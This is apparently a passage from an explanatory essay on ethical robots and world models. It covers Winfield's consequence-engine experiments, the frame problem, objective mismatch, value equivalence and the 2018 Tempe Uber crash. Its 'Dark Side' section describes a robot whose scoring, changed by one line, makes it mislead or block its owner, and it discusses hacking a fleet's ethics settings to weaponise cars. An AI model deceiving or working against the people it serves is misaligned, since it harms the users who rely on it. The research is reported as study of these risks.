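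The rule puts any reduction in the human's danger ahead of the robot's safety. It would accept a rise from 0 to 10 in the robot's danger to lower the human's from 10 to 9. Winfield and colleagues point out that the rule resembles Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. In this example the robot breaks the first half of the law to keep the second. They don't claim that the robot is ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

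The real robot chose among about 30 actions. The experimenters laid a 6 by 5 grid of possible destinations over a square metre around the hole and the goal. A formula gave higher scores to points nearer A's goal. When the simulation showed that another robot was in danger, a second, stronger term favoured points nearer that robot. Winfield and colleagues say that this term was not strictly necessary but made A react much faster. Some of A's readiness to help therefore came from the designers' knowledge that approaching H would help, not from A's simulations.

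### Three trials

In the first trial, A was alone, and the straight line from its starting point to its goal ran through the hole. A went around the hole every time.

The second trial added H, which headed straight for the hole. A set off towards its goal as before. Once the simulation predicted that H would fall, A left its path and drove in front of H. H's collision avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and A went on to its goal. A rescued H in every run.

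For the third trial the experimenters added another stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. The rule says nothing about how to compare danger to one person with danger to another. They ran this trial 33 times:

| Robots saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

A saved at least one robot in 19 runs (about 58%). On his blog, Winfield writes that there was clearly time to save one. In videos of the failed runs, A started towards one robot, turned almost at once towards the other, and lost too much time to reach either.

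A wavered because the engine started over every half-second and kept no record of which robot A had set out to save. H and H2 were in equal danger, so the scores did not favour finishing one rescue over starting the other. Each simulation also had A carry out a single action to the end, although the real A could change course at the next cycle.

Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise. Real robots never start from exactly the same spot or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes predicted danger for one of the two robots slightly before the other. A then set off towards that robot, and because the engine ran only twice a second, the head start could be enough to settle which robot A rescued. With one robot out of danger, the situation was the same as in the second trial. In three runs, A rescued the first robot so quickly that it also reached the other in time.

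The experimenters could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide the rule. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one kind of person over another. It is a weaker reason not to make the robot stick to a choice, since H and H2 were identical and almost any fixed choice would have been better than none. A reader commenting under Winfield's post quoted Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots faced with equal harms choose at random and then stick to the choice. A delivery robot that kept switching between the blocked door and the detour would fail its patient in the same way, even if it had correctly predicted the result of each route.

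Winfield reports in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read the paper and gave a limited endorsement. She thought the robot could take account of one kind of moral consideration, since any plausible moral theory must give some weight to consequences. This is a much weaker claim than that it can choose the right action all things considered. Winfield classes the robot as one of Moor's explicit ethical agents because it compares the consequences of its actions under a rule. But he also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it can neither depart from the rule nor justify what it did.

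### How much a robot can simulate in half a second

The engine had half a second to try out all of A's actions. Its simulator, an open-source program called Stage, ran about 600 times faster than real time, which gave a simulation budget of:

0.5 s × 600 = 300 simulated seconds = 30 actions × 10 s each

In ten seconds A could travel at most a metre, and H about 70 cm. Either looking 20 seconds ahead or running the engine four times a second would have halved the number of actions to 15.

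More detailed simulations run more slowly. If a more realistic simulator ran at only 60 times real time, the budget would fall to 30 seconds of simulated time. That would be enough to simulate three actions for ten seconds each, or thirty actions for one second each, but A could move only 10 cm in one second. Winfield cites ECCE-Robot, a humanoid whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real time on a workstation. At that speed, simulating one action ten seconds ahead would take 40 seconds. The e-pucks could use a consequence engine in real time largely because they are so simple.

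With too little detail, the reality gap widens until the predictions are no longer useful. Winfield suggests that a robot might vary the level of detail according to the hazard. It could also start simulating only when something nearby begins to move, and slow down during the simulation to gain time.

Simulating only one action at a time, with no change of course along the way, also reduced the computation needed. If A could choose again among 30 actions every half-second, ten seconds would contain 20 choices and 30²⁰ possible sequences, about 3 × 10²⁹, which is too many for any simulator to try.

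### What the experimenters supplied

Robot A perceived very little for itself. An external motion-capture system tracked reflective markers on the robots and sent A their positions, and the experimenters told A where the hole was. A used its own sensors only to avoid nearby obstacles. The robot's small computer could not run the simulator, so a laptop ran it and communicated with A wirelessly. The engineers had programmed the world model in advance, and A could not have responded to a change in the arena, such as a second hole.

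A therefore had hardly any of the uncertainty that a belief state is meant to represent. It was given the facts of its dilemma, as the reader of a trolley problem is. The trials are good evidence that a robot can use a world model and a self-model to foresee and prevent harm, but they didn't test whether it could acquire those models itself.

### A crowded corridor

*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) describes how Christian Blum, who had programmed the robots, tested the engine in a busier setting. One e-puck with a consequence engine had to travel two metres along a corridor where five others were moving. Its only task was to reach the far end while staying at least 22 cm from every other robot. Blum compared it with a purely reactive robot that drove straight at the goal and swerved when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. He ran each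 version 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation, using the same starting positions for both.

| | Reactive, real | Engine, real | Reactive, simulated | Engine, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot closer than 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance covered | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

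With real robots, the engine cut the share of time in danger by more than 90%, but the journey took 61% longer and covered 37% more ground. The comparison favours the engine because its designers had programmed it specifically to keep 22 cm away. The reactive robot had no such instruction, and its infrared avoidance still prevented collisions.

The simulated runs show what the engine could do with a nearly perfect model. In those runs, the same simulator produced both the predictions and the events, and the time in danger fell to 0.3%. The time in danger was about six times as high in the real corridor, even though the motion-capture system measured positions very precisely and the engine's model included the exact controller that the other robots ran. People would be harder to predict than these robots, which at best resembled pedestrians absorbed in their phones.

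Blum also found ways to use the limited simulation time more efficiently. The engine ignored destinations and robots outside an "attention area", which extended further in front of the robot than behind it. It also varied how far into the future it simulated, from 7.5 to 15 seconds. If an action was safe in simulation, the engine looked 50% further ahead at the next update, and if the action led to danger, it shortened the look-ahead by 20% and ran the simulation again. It needed about nine simulations per update on average.

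The ten-second limit on the simulation saved time and also kept the robot from becoming too cautious to move. In a crowd, almost any path leads to a close encounter if the simulation runs for long enough, so a robot that looked too far ahead would find every action dangerous and stop. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* proposes giving less weight to distant dangers, though the limit already had a similar effect by excluding them. The paper also predicts trouble if two robots that both ran such simulations met in the corridor. Each would expect the other to go straight on, and both might step aside again and again, like two pedestrians on a pavement.

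### Humanoid robots and spoken orders

The e-puck trials had left out Asimov's second law, which requires robots to obey people unless that would break the first law. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) added it in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, using two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. The arena contained two small tables, one of which counted as dangerous. One robot, H, could tell the other, A, aloud which table to walk to. A used the direction of H's head to work out where H was going.

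Robot A's model of the human consisted of four assumptions. H walks in a straight line to its goal, it is less safe the closer it gets to the dangerous table, it stops if A comes within half a metre, and it prefers A to follow its orders. An "Ethical Layer", which ran about once a second, considered up to five actions: going to either table, or stepping into H's path at one of three points. For each action it predicted where H would end up and calculated H's safety as:

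safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is H's final distance from the dangerous table in metres. The score is 0.08 at the table and 0.92 half a metre away. If an action left H more than about 36 cm from the table, giving a score above 0.75, the layer evaluated that action by A's own safety and by whether A obeyed H. Otherwise, it considered only H's safety.

Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments with the same code. When H stood still and gave no orders, A abandoned its preset goal, the dangerous table, and went to the safe one. When H ordered A to the dangerous table, A went there. When H walked towards the danger, A stepped into its path, although this took A closer to the danger than H ever came. In the last experiment, H gave A an order and then walked towards the danger. A stopped H before carrying out the order.

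The layer imposed the best action only if it scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, so that small measurement errors would not make the robot keep switching between actions. Vanderelst and Winfield did not test this rule with two people in danger. Applied literally, it would not have solved the e-puck's dilemma, because the scores of two equally good rescues differ by less than 0.2. The layer would have imposed neither rescue, and A would have continued with whatever it had been doing.

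### The same model with a different aim

A year later, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that little of this behaviour depended on the model. They imagine a robot assistant called Walter, whose owner is playing a shell game against a swindler. Walter can see which cup hides the ball and can point it out. In the laboratory version, two buttons on the floor replaced the cups. A red NAO robot played the owner, and a blue NAO played Walter and knew which button was correct.

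Walter had five possible actions. It could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either button. Its model of the player included the assumption that the player would go wherever Walter pointed. For each action Walter predicted where both robots would end up, and then calculated two scores with the same formula as before, except that d was now the distance from the incorrect button. The player's score was q_h and Walter's own was q_e. One line of code determined which score counted:

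| Version | Value of an action | If the player heads for the incorrect button | If the player heads for the correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Walter points to the correct one | Walter does nothing |
| Competitive | q_e | Walter goes to the correct one itself | Walter goes there too and blocks the player |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Walter does nothing | Walter points to the incorrect one |

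Suppose the player is heading for the correct button. If Walter does nothing, the player's score will be close to 1. If Walter points to the other button, the player will go there and score 0.08. The ethical version compares 1 with 0.08 and does nothing. The aggressive version makes the same predictions and differs only in reversing the sign of the scores, so it compares −1 with −0.08 and points.

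Vanderelst and Winfield were not surprised, since helping and harming a person take the same knowledge of what that person wants and will do. They worried that a manufacturer might secretly make its robots exploit their users, as Volkswagen had cheated in emissions tests, or that an owner might choose harmful settings. They thought hacking was the most serious risk, because somebody who broke into the ethics settings of a fleet of driverless cars could turn them all into weapons. They accepted that attackers can also hack cars without explicit ethics, but argued that those cars would be much harder to weaponise, because no small set of rules governs how they treat people.

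In 2017 they recommended a separate Ethical Layer partly because engineers could examine and verify it independently of the rest of the robot. A year later they considered the same separation a weakness, since an attacker would know exactly where to make the change. The experiment shows only how easy the change is for someone who can already edit the code, not how easily an outsider could gain that access.

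The paper's conclusion changed too. In a 2016 draft, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, with legislation to prevent misuse. In *The dark side of ethical robots*, Winfield judged that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and proposed that a robot should need permission from a secure server before it switched on its ethical functions. By the time the final version appeared, he and Vanderelst doubted that encryption or such a server would stop determined hackers, who might steal the keys. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield questioned whether driverless cars and other safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all. He still wanted designers to make every robot as harmless as they could, like Moor's implicit ethical agents.

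A better model would not have made the aggressive Walter behave better. Walter could mislead the player only because it correctly assumed that the player would go wherever it pointed, and it would have done less harm if that assumption had been false. Accurate models don't guarantee good conduct, because how a robot uses its predictions depends on how someone has told it to score them.

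## Deciding what the model should contain

Winfield's engineers decided that robot A's world model would contain an arena, a hole and other robots that drove in straight lines. An office building contains far more than anyone could write down, from the pattern on the carpet to the cleaner on the stepladder, so the designers of a delivery robot have to leave out nearly all of it. If they leave out the stepladder, the robot will treat the push as harmless, however carefully it weighs harms.

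### What an action leaves alone

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a narrow form of this difficulty in 1969, when describing actions in formal logic. They wanted to prove that a person who looks up a number in a phone book can then call it. The proof failed until they added, among other things, that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. The frame problem, as they called it, is how to state what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't change.

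Suppose the delivery robot's designers write two rules:

- Unlocked(door) holds after Unlock(door)
- At(robot, place) holds after Drive(place)

The robot unlocks the office door and drives to the lift. From the rules for these two actions, it can deduce that it is at the lift, but not that the door is still unlocked, because neither rule excludes the possibility that driving locks doors. The designers can add a frame axiom, a statement that driving doesn't change locks. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties need almost M × N frame axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains. A robot with 30 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need nearly 30,000.

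The obvious remedy is to assume that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. This default has an open-ended list of exceptions, such as office doors that lock themselves, so classical logic, in which a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, can't express it. Logicians developed systems that allow such cancellations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved. A simulator like Winfield's has the default built in, because an object stays where it is unless a rule moves it.

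### Knowing what is relevant

The default doesn't tell a robot which changes to look for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this wider problem in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but its bomb goes off while it is still listing thousands of implications to ignore.

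Drew McDermott described the usual engineering answer as letting sleeping dogs lie. The program updates the facts it expects an action to change and doesn't examine the rest. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates the cup's position. It doesn't consider whether there is a spoon in the cup, because its goal has nothing to do with spoons. This approach is sensible for making tea but dangerous in a moral dilemma, because the people an action harms as a side effect are often not part of the goal, like the cleaner behind the door.

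Designers could instead list which facts matter in which context. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, objected that the robot would then have to recognise the context by picking out its relevant features. Which features are relevant depends on a wider context, which the robot would also have to recognise, and so on without end. One reply is that people also overlook consequences, so a robot only needs to stop thinking at a reasonable point. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that this doesn't settle where that point should be.

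Fodor also showed that the default assumption, that most actions leave most things alone, depends on the designers' vocabulary. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe, and the assumption no longer holds. Nobody would put fridgeons in a robot's model, but logic alone doesn't exclude them, so the designers have to choose the right categories first.

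### The robot and the soda cans

In 2012 Gordon Briggs applied the frame problem to machine ethics in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. He pointed out that other researchers had assumed a robot already knew the morally relevant facts, such as whether a soldier was surrendering. Even a perfect ethical reasoner will give wrong answers if its facts are wrong.

Briggs isolated the problem by imagining a robot, M1, whose only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that belongs to anyone but its operator. M1 refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. But if the operator steers M1 in front of the tower and orders it to go straight, M1 drives into the cans, because it has no rule linking "go straight" to a fallen tower. Its designers can add that rule, but the red tower may also be hidden behind another tower, or another tower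 may topple onto it. If they let M1 throw or repaint things, they have even more cases to cover.

The operator can also lie. If the robot believes everything it hears, the operator can get it to knock down the red tower by saying that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. If the robot trusts its sensors over the operator, he can claim instead that the owner has given him the tower. If the robot stops believing any operator who has given a forbidden order, it becomes useless to people who just mixed up the towers and want to correct themselves.

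Briggs concluded that the robot also has to model what its operator knows and intends. The robot could object that going straight will knock down the red tower, and see whether the operator withdraws the order. He admitted that the robot would then be judging whether a person is trustworthy from more statements by the same person. The soda cans are a thought experiment, so they can't show how often real robots would fail like this, but they show that a simple ethical rule can require a complicated model. The delivery robot would have the same problem if someone in the corridor told it that the cleaner had gone home.

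### What training keeps

Designers who train a model can choose a training objective, usually an error to reduce, instead of listing what the model should contain. The network tends to keep whatever information helps reduce that error.

A network trained to predict every pixel of the next camera image has plenty to learn from. But as *QQWorld* (2026) points out, it must also model visual details that may be irrelevant to control, which makes repeated rollouts computationally demanding. Suppose the delivery robot's camera produces images of 640 by 480 pixels, with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. The lock's indicator light covers 25 pixels. If the model predicts pure green and the light is pure red, the total squared error rises by about 3.3 million. If the model gets 100,000 pixels of carpet slightly wrong, by 4 in each colour, the error rises by 4.8 million. Training would therefore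 prioritise correcting the carpet over correcting the light, even though the light shows whether the door will open.

Predicting the state instead of the image removes the carpet but not the underlying problem, which Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called objective mismatch. An agent that learns a dynamics model and then plans with it solves two separate problems:

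training: choose θ to maximise Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

control: choose actions to maximise the expected sum of r(s, a)

The first line trains the model to assign high probability to the next states s′ in its training data. The second uses the model to collect reward r. The reward doesn't appear in the first line, so nothing in training favors accuracy where the reward depends on it.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a simulated task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. When they tested the models on data from expert runs, the more accurate models tended to earn more reward. On data that covered the whole range of states, they found no clear trend. They then took one good model and searched for small changes to the last layer of its network, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower its reward without reducing its accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to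 98, while accuracy on held-out data improved slightly. Anyone choosing between the two models by accuracy would have picked the one that earned less reward. The experiment shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them.

As one remedy, they tried giving more weight to training data close to the best course of action. This helped the cartpole agent when data was scarce, but it only works if the designers already know the best course. It also gives the least weight to unusual situations, such as, for the delivery robot, a person lying in the corridor. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, instead trained the model and the policy on a single objective that gives a lower limit on the expected reward. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, survey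 many other attempts. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), designers can often tolerate the mismatch while the agent has one task, but need to address it when the environment changes.

### Models that are equally good for a purpose

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should spend it on what planning needs. Many planning methods repeat one calculation, the Bellman update:

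T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here v is a function that gives each state a number, typically an estimate of the reward still to come. The policy π chooses the action A, the model predicts the next state S′, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions v if they produce the same updates for all of them. An agent planning with those policies and functions can use either model with the same results, so its designers may as well choose the simpler one.

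The more policies and functions the designers include, the fewer models qualify. For a world with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, Grimm and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of independent ways a qualifying model can differ from the true one. If the policies together cover all four actions, each new function that isn't a weighted sum of the others lowers this limit by 40. Ten such functions reduce it to zero, leaving only the true model.

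Grimm and colleagues also proved that training for predictive accuracy can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In small simulated tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained for accuracy, especially when the models were too small to represent everything. The researchers regard DeepMind's MuZero as an application of value equivalence.

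### The bag and the child

A value-equivalent model can drop anything that doesn't affect the chosen functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents this as an advantage because such models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task, but whether it is one depends on how the designers define the task.

Suppose the designers reward the delivery robot only for speed, with −1 for every second until it delivers the parcel. Something is lying on the corridor floor, either a bag or a sleeping child. Going round it and on to the office takes 40 seconds. If the robot drives straight on, its bumper touches the object and stops the motors. It then has to go round anyway, having lost 10 seconds. With no discount (γ = 1), the Bellman update gives:

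| Action | Bag | Sleeping child |
|---|---|---|
| Go round, speed only | −40 | −40 |
| Drive straight on, speed only | −50 | −50 |
| Drive straight on, injury included | −50 | −150 |

The first two rows are the same for the bag and the child, so a model with a single state, "obstacle", is value equivalent to one that distinguishes them, and it takes less capacity. Zhu describes a stricter standard, bisimulation, which treats two states as the same only if every action brings the same reward and leads to equivalent next states. Bisimulation would also treat the bag and the child as the same, because bumping into either delays the robot for the same amount of time.

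With the speed reward, the robot goes round both bags and children, so the designers might not notice that the model doesn't distinguish them. But suppose the parcel is the adrenaline injector and the robot can save a minute by shoving the obstacle aside. It should shove a bag but not a child. An ethical layer added on top of the model would only receive "obstacle", because the model would have discarded the difference the camera recorded. If one obstacle in 200 was a child, the layer could at best treat every obstacle as having a 0.5% chance of being one.

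The last row of the table adds a function that counts an injury as −1,000 and assumes that driving on injures the child with probability 0.1. The update for the child becomes −50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −150, and the merged model no longer qualifies. So if the designers include harm in the training objective, the model has to keep the facts that harm depends on. But the designers have to anticipate each kind of harm, and to compute the penalty during training they need a way to tell which obstacles are children.

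Value equivalence allows a model to merge the child and the bag into one state but doesn't require it. A large network, or one that also has to reconstruct the camera image, may well keep them separate because they look different. Zhu calls a latent representation "control sufficient" if an agent using it can do as well as one that has the full history. The merged state meets this standard when speed is the only reward, so the standard doesn't ensure that a representation keeps distinctions the reward ignores.

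### Attaching words to numbers

Even if a trained model distinguishes the child from the bag, it does so in a list of numbers that nobody has labelled. To apply an ethical rule that mentions a "person", the agent needs some way to identify persons from those numbers.

Engineers usually train a detector by showing the network labelled examples, such as pictures with and without people, and fitting a formula that separates the resulting latent states. In the simplest version, the detector reports a person when w · z, a weighted sum of the latent numbers, exceeds a threshold. If most of the people in the pictures are standing, the formula may detect upright shapes instead and miss a child asleep on the floor. Harm is even harder to detect because, under the definition that Richens and colleagues use, it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which no picture shows.

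In 2020, John Wentworth named a more general version of this difficulty the pointers problem. People care about things such as children and injuries, which are variables in their models of the world, and not only about what they observe. A building manager wants the child to be unhurt whether or not anybody ever finds out. To give the robot the manager's goal, its designers have to find what corresponds to "child" and "unhurt" in the robot's model. There may be no good match, as with the robot whose model contains only obstacles. Some variables in people's models also don't correspond to anything in the world. If somebody wants a ghost to be at peace, it isn't clear what a robot with an accurate model should do for them.

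Even a good match can break when engineers retrain the network. Suppose the old network produced z and the new one produces z′ = Rz, where R rotates or reorders the numbers. The new network can predict exactly as well as the old one, because z′ contains the same information as z. But the right formula for a person is now w · R⁻¹z′. If the engineers keep using w · z′, the detector will respond to some other mixture of features. They can fix this by keeping the labelled pictures and refitting the detector to them after each retraining.

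Refitting is not enough when the model's categories have changed. An agent's goal refers to states or objects in its model, so if the agent replaces the model, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011. He sketched a remedy for models with finitely many states: find the mapping between the old and new states that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible, and use it to transfer the goal's scores from the old states to the new ones.

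This remedy is not enough for the corridor robot. If a better camera leads the robot to replace "obstacle" with "bag" and "child", both new states will behave like the old one in every respect that the old model represented, so both will inherit its score. The robot could then tell a child from a bag but would value them equally. The old model couldn't express the moral difference between them, so carrying over the old goal can't supply it, and somebody has to add it after the change. This takes one line of code if the engineers notice the new state, but nothing alerts them when a learned model starts to represent children.

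### Predicting images or predicting summaries

Researchers disagree about whether a world model should generate images. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, is the best-known opponent of generating them. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in seed funding. According to Dina, he argues that a child learns more from watching the world than a chatbot learns from text.

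LeCun proposed an alternative to image generation, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Like other latent models, it has an encoder and a part that predicts the next latent state, here called the predictor. Training compares the prediction with what the encoder produces from the next real image:

error = ‖ predictor(z(t), a(t)) − encoder(o(t+1)) ‖²

In latent prediction, the network predicts the encoder's representation of the future instead of the image itself, so it doesn't have to draw details such as the carpet. It also loses nothing if the encoder drops details that nobody could predict, such as how the light will flicker. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) argues that planning needs accurate predictions of how different actions lead to different futures, not photorealistic images. Some evidence supports this view. In the experiments of *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World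 Models* (2026), latent prediction worked better than predicting the input itself when observations were unpredictable. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) also reports a study that attributed the action-relevant information in video models to training them to predict rather than reconstruct. Latent planning is also much faster.

The same freedom to drop details creates the main risk, which is that the encoder will drop all of them. If it gave every input the same latent state, it would have the lowest possible error but be useless, so designers need some way to prevent this collapse. *LeWorldModel* (2026) does so by pushing the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution, according to Zhu. This keeps the latent states from being identical, but it doesn't determine which differences they record. People also can't read a latent state directly. *From Generation to Simulation* counts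 the lack of readable output as a drawback of the approach, and it would be a serious one for an inspector who wanted to know whether the delivery robot had noticed the child.

World Labs takes the opposite approach with *Atlas* (2026), a model trained on text, images, video and 3D data to generate views of a scene from any camera position. Given one photograph of the front of a robot, Atlas can draw its back. World Labs argues that such general-purpose models can simulate the real world in high fidelity and help robots plan. *H-JEPA* (2026) develops a competing latent method but acknowledges that models trained on large amounts of real video can produce realistic and varied simulations. A person can also look at the generated video and see whether there is a child in it.

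But a generative model also fills in what its input doesn't show. World Labs says that the more images Atlas receives, the less it fills in, and that users sometimes want an exact reconstruction instead. For a film designer, a plausible guess about what lies behind a closed door may be enough. A delivery robot needs to know that this is a guess and how likely the alternatives are, which a single generated view doesn't show. Realism doesn't guarantee correct physics either. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) says it is unclear whether realistic video models reliably capture physical laws, and therefore whether they help with planning.

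Neither kind of training measures harm. A generative model is likely to draw the child, because the child takes up part of the image, but the robot still needs a detector to recognise it. Whether a latent model keeps the child depends on its encoder and training data. Some designs, such as DINO-WM, use an encoder already trained on other images and inherit whatever distinctions it makes. If the encoder is trained together with the predictor, the result also depends on how far ahead the model predicts. For a few seconds, a sleeping child and a bag both lie still, so representing them identically doesn't make the predictions worse. Over ten minutes, the child may wake up and crawl away. To predict that far ahead accurately, a network trained on recordings in which children do wake up has to distinguish the child from the bag, even if nothing in its training marks children as important.

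## Keeping the model matched to the surroundings

The delivery robot needs a model that can tell a child from a bag and that records which of the two is on the floor now. The robot has to fill in its model when it enters the corridor, then correct it as people move, doors open and its own position changes. Driverless cars have to do the same at higher speed, and investigators have published detailed accounts of two crashes in which the car's record of a pedestrian was wrong.

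### From sensor readings to a current state

The robot's software runs a loop many times a second. It first detects that something is there, for example from a cluster of laser reflections that doesn't fit the walls or floor. It then classifies the cluster as a person, a trolley or an unknown object.

Next, the software has to determine whether this is an object it is already tracking, a step engineers call data association. Estimates of movement often depend on it. If a person was 2.0 metres along the corridor half a second ago and is at 2.7 metres now, they are walking at 1.4 metres per second. But if the software treats the second sighting as a new object, it has only one position for that object, so it can't calculate a velocity and has to assume a speed and direction.

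The sensors measure positions relative to the robot, so the robot must also locate itself. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how an Uber test car did this in 2018. Engineers had driven the route by hand to record its kerbs, signs, lane markings and buildings. During a test, the software matched sensor data, mainly from the lidar (a laser scanner), against that record. It used GPS only to find the car's position when the system was switched on. Errors in self-location affect everything else in the model. A car that misjudges its heading by two degrees will misplace a pedestrian 30 metres away by about a metre. Winfield's robots avoided this problem because an external tracking system supplied their positions.

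The software then combines its prediction with the sensor's measurement. Suppose it predicted that the person would be at 2.7 metres, with a typical error of 0.2, and the sensor measures 2.9 metres, with a typical error of 0.1. The standard method, the Kalman filter, weights each figure by one over its squared error, so the weights are 25 and 100. The new estimate is (25 × 2.7 + 100 × 2.9) / 125 = 2.86 metres, with a typical error of about 0.09.

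Finally, the robot has to keep objects in its model after it can no longer see them. If the person steps behind a pillar, their position becomes less certain. After three seconds, someone who walks at up to 1.4 metres per second could be anywhere within about 4 metres of where they disappeared.

One formula covers both prediction and correction:

b(t+1)(s′) ∝ p(o(t+1) | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s, a(t)) × b(t)(s), summed over every s

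The sum uses the dynamics model to predict the next state s′ from the old belief. The factor in front then weights each possible next state by how likely the new observation would be in that state. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot divides by the total to make its beliefs add up to 1. The locked-door calculation in the first section was an example of this update.

Learned models imitate the same two steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a formulation in which a network predicts the latent state z(t) from z(t−1) and the last action, then revises it using the new observation. Training rewards revised states that explain the observation and penalises revisions that depart far from the prediction. The method assumes that z(t−1) summarises everything relevant in the past. If z(t−1) no longer includes the person behind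 the pillar, the network cannot recover them until they reappear. Li and colleagues also note that coarse or two-dimensional layouts contain too little geometry to handle hidden objects well, and that three-dimensional grids better support forecasting and control.

### A pedestrian behind a van

A driverless car is approaching a parked van. Based on experience with similar streets, there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian is standing behind it. If someone is there, the car's detector reports a pedestrian 80% of the time, perhaps from a glimpse of feet under the van. If nobody is there, the detector falsely reports a pedestrian 5% of the time.

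| | Pedestrian there | Nobody there | Belief in a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Detection | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64 |
| No detection | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 0.02 |

Even after a detection, there is a 36% chance that nobody is behind the van, because vans with nobody behind them are much more common. After a non-detection, the chance that someone is there falls to about 2%.

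That figure depends on the hit rate being 0.8 for this van and this viewing angle. If the van hides a pedestrian completely, the hit rate falls to 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate, and a non-detection leaves the belief at 0.1. A car that used its average hit rate here would treat a blocked view as evidence of an empty road. Looking again from the same place wouldn't help, since the van would still be in the way.

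A moral rule such as "never drive at a person" doesn't specify what the car should do when it believes there is a 0.02 probability that someone is there. The car's designers could apply the rule only above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the car would brake at 0.64 and treat the road as clear at 0.02. With a threshold of 0.01, it would brake for every such van, with or without a detection, although 90% of those vans would have nobody behind them. If the rule forbade any action that might hit someone, the car could hardly move.

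The alternative is to weigh the risk. Suppose a pedestrian behind the van has a 5% chance of stepping out too late for the car to stop at its normal speed. If the car detects no one, the chance that it hits someone is about 0.023 × 0.05, or one in 875. A single car might pass hundreds of vans without hitting anyone, but a fleet that passed 10,000 a day would hit about 11 people a day. Slowing down would delay each passenger by a few seconds and prevent most of these collisions. Someone who objects to trading injuries against delays could instead set a ceiling on the risk, or require the car to drive slowly enough to stop for anyone who might emerge from a hidden space.

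The rules that weigh or limit risk need the full belief, including its uncertainty. If the detector passes on only "no pedestrian", they receive the same input for an open road and for a road with a van that might be hiding a child.

### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, and according to the NTSB, the system reported no sensor failure. Its software kept changing its classification of her:

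| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
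| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
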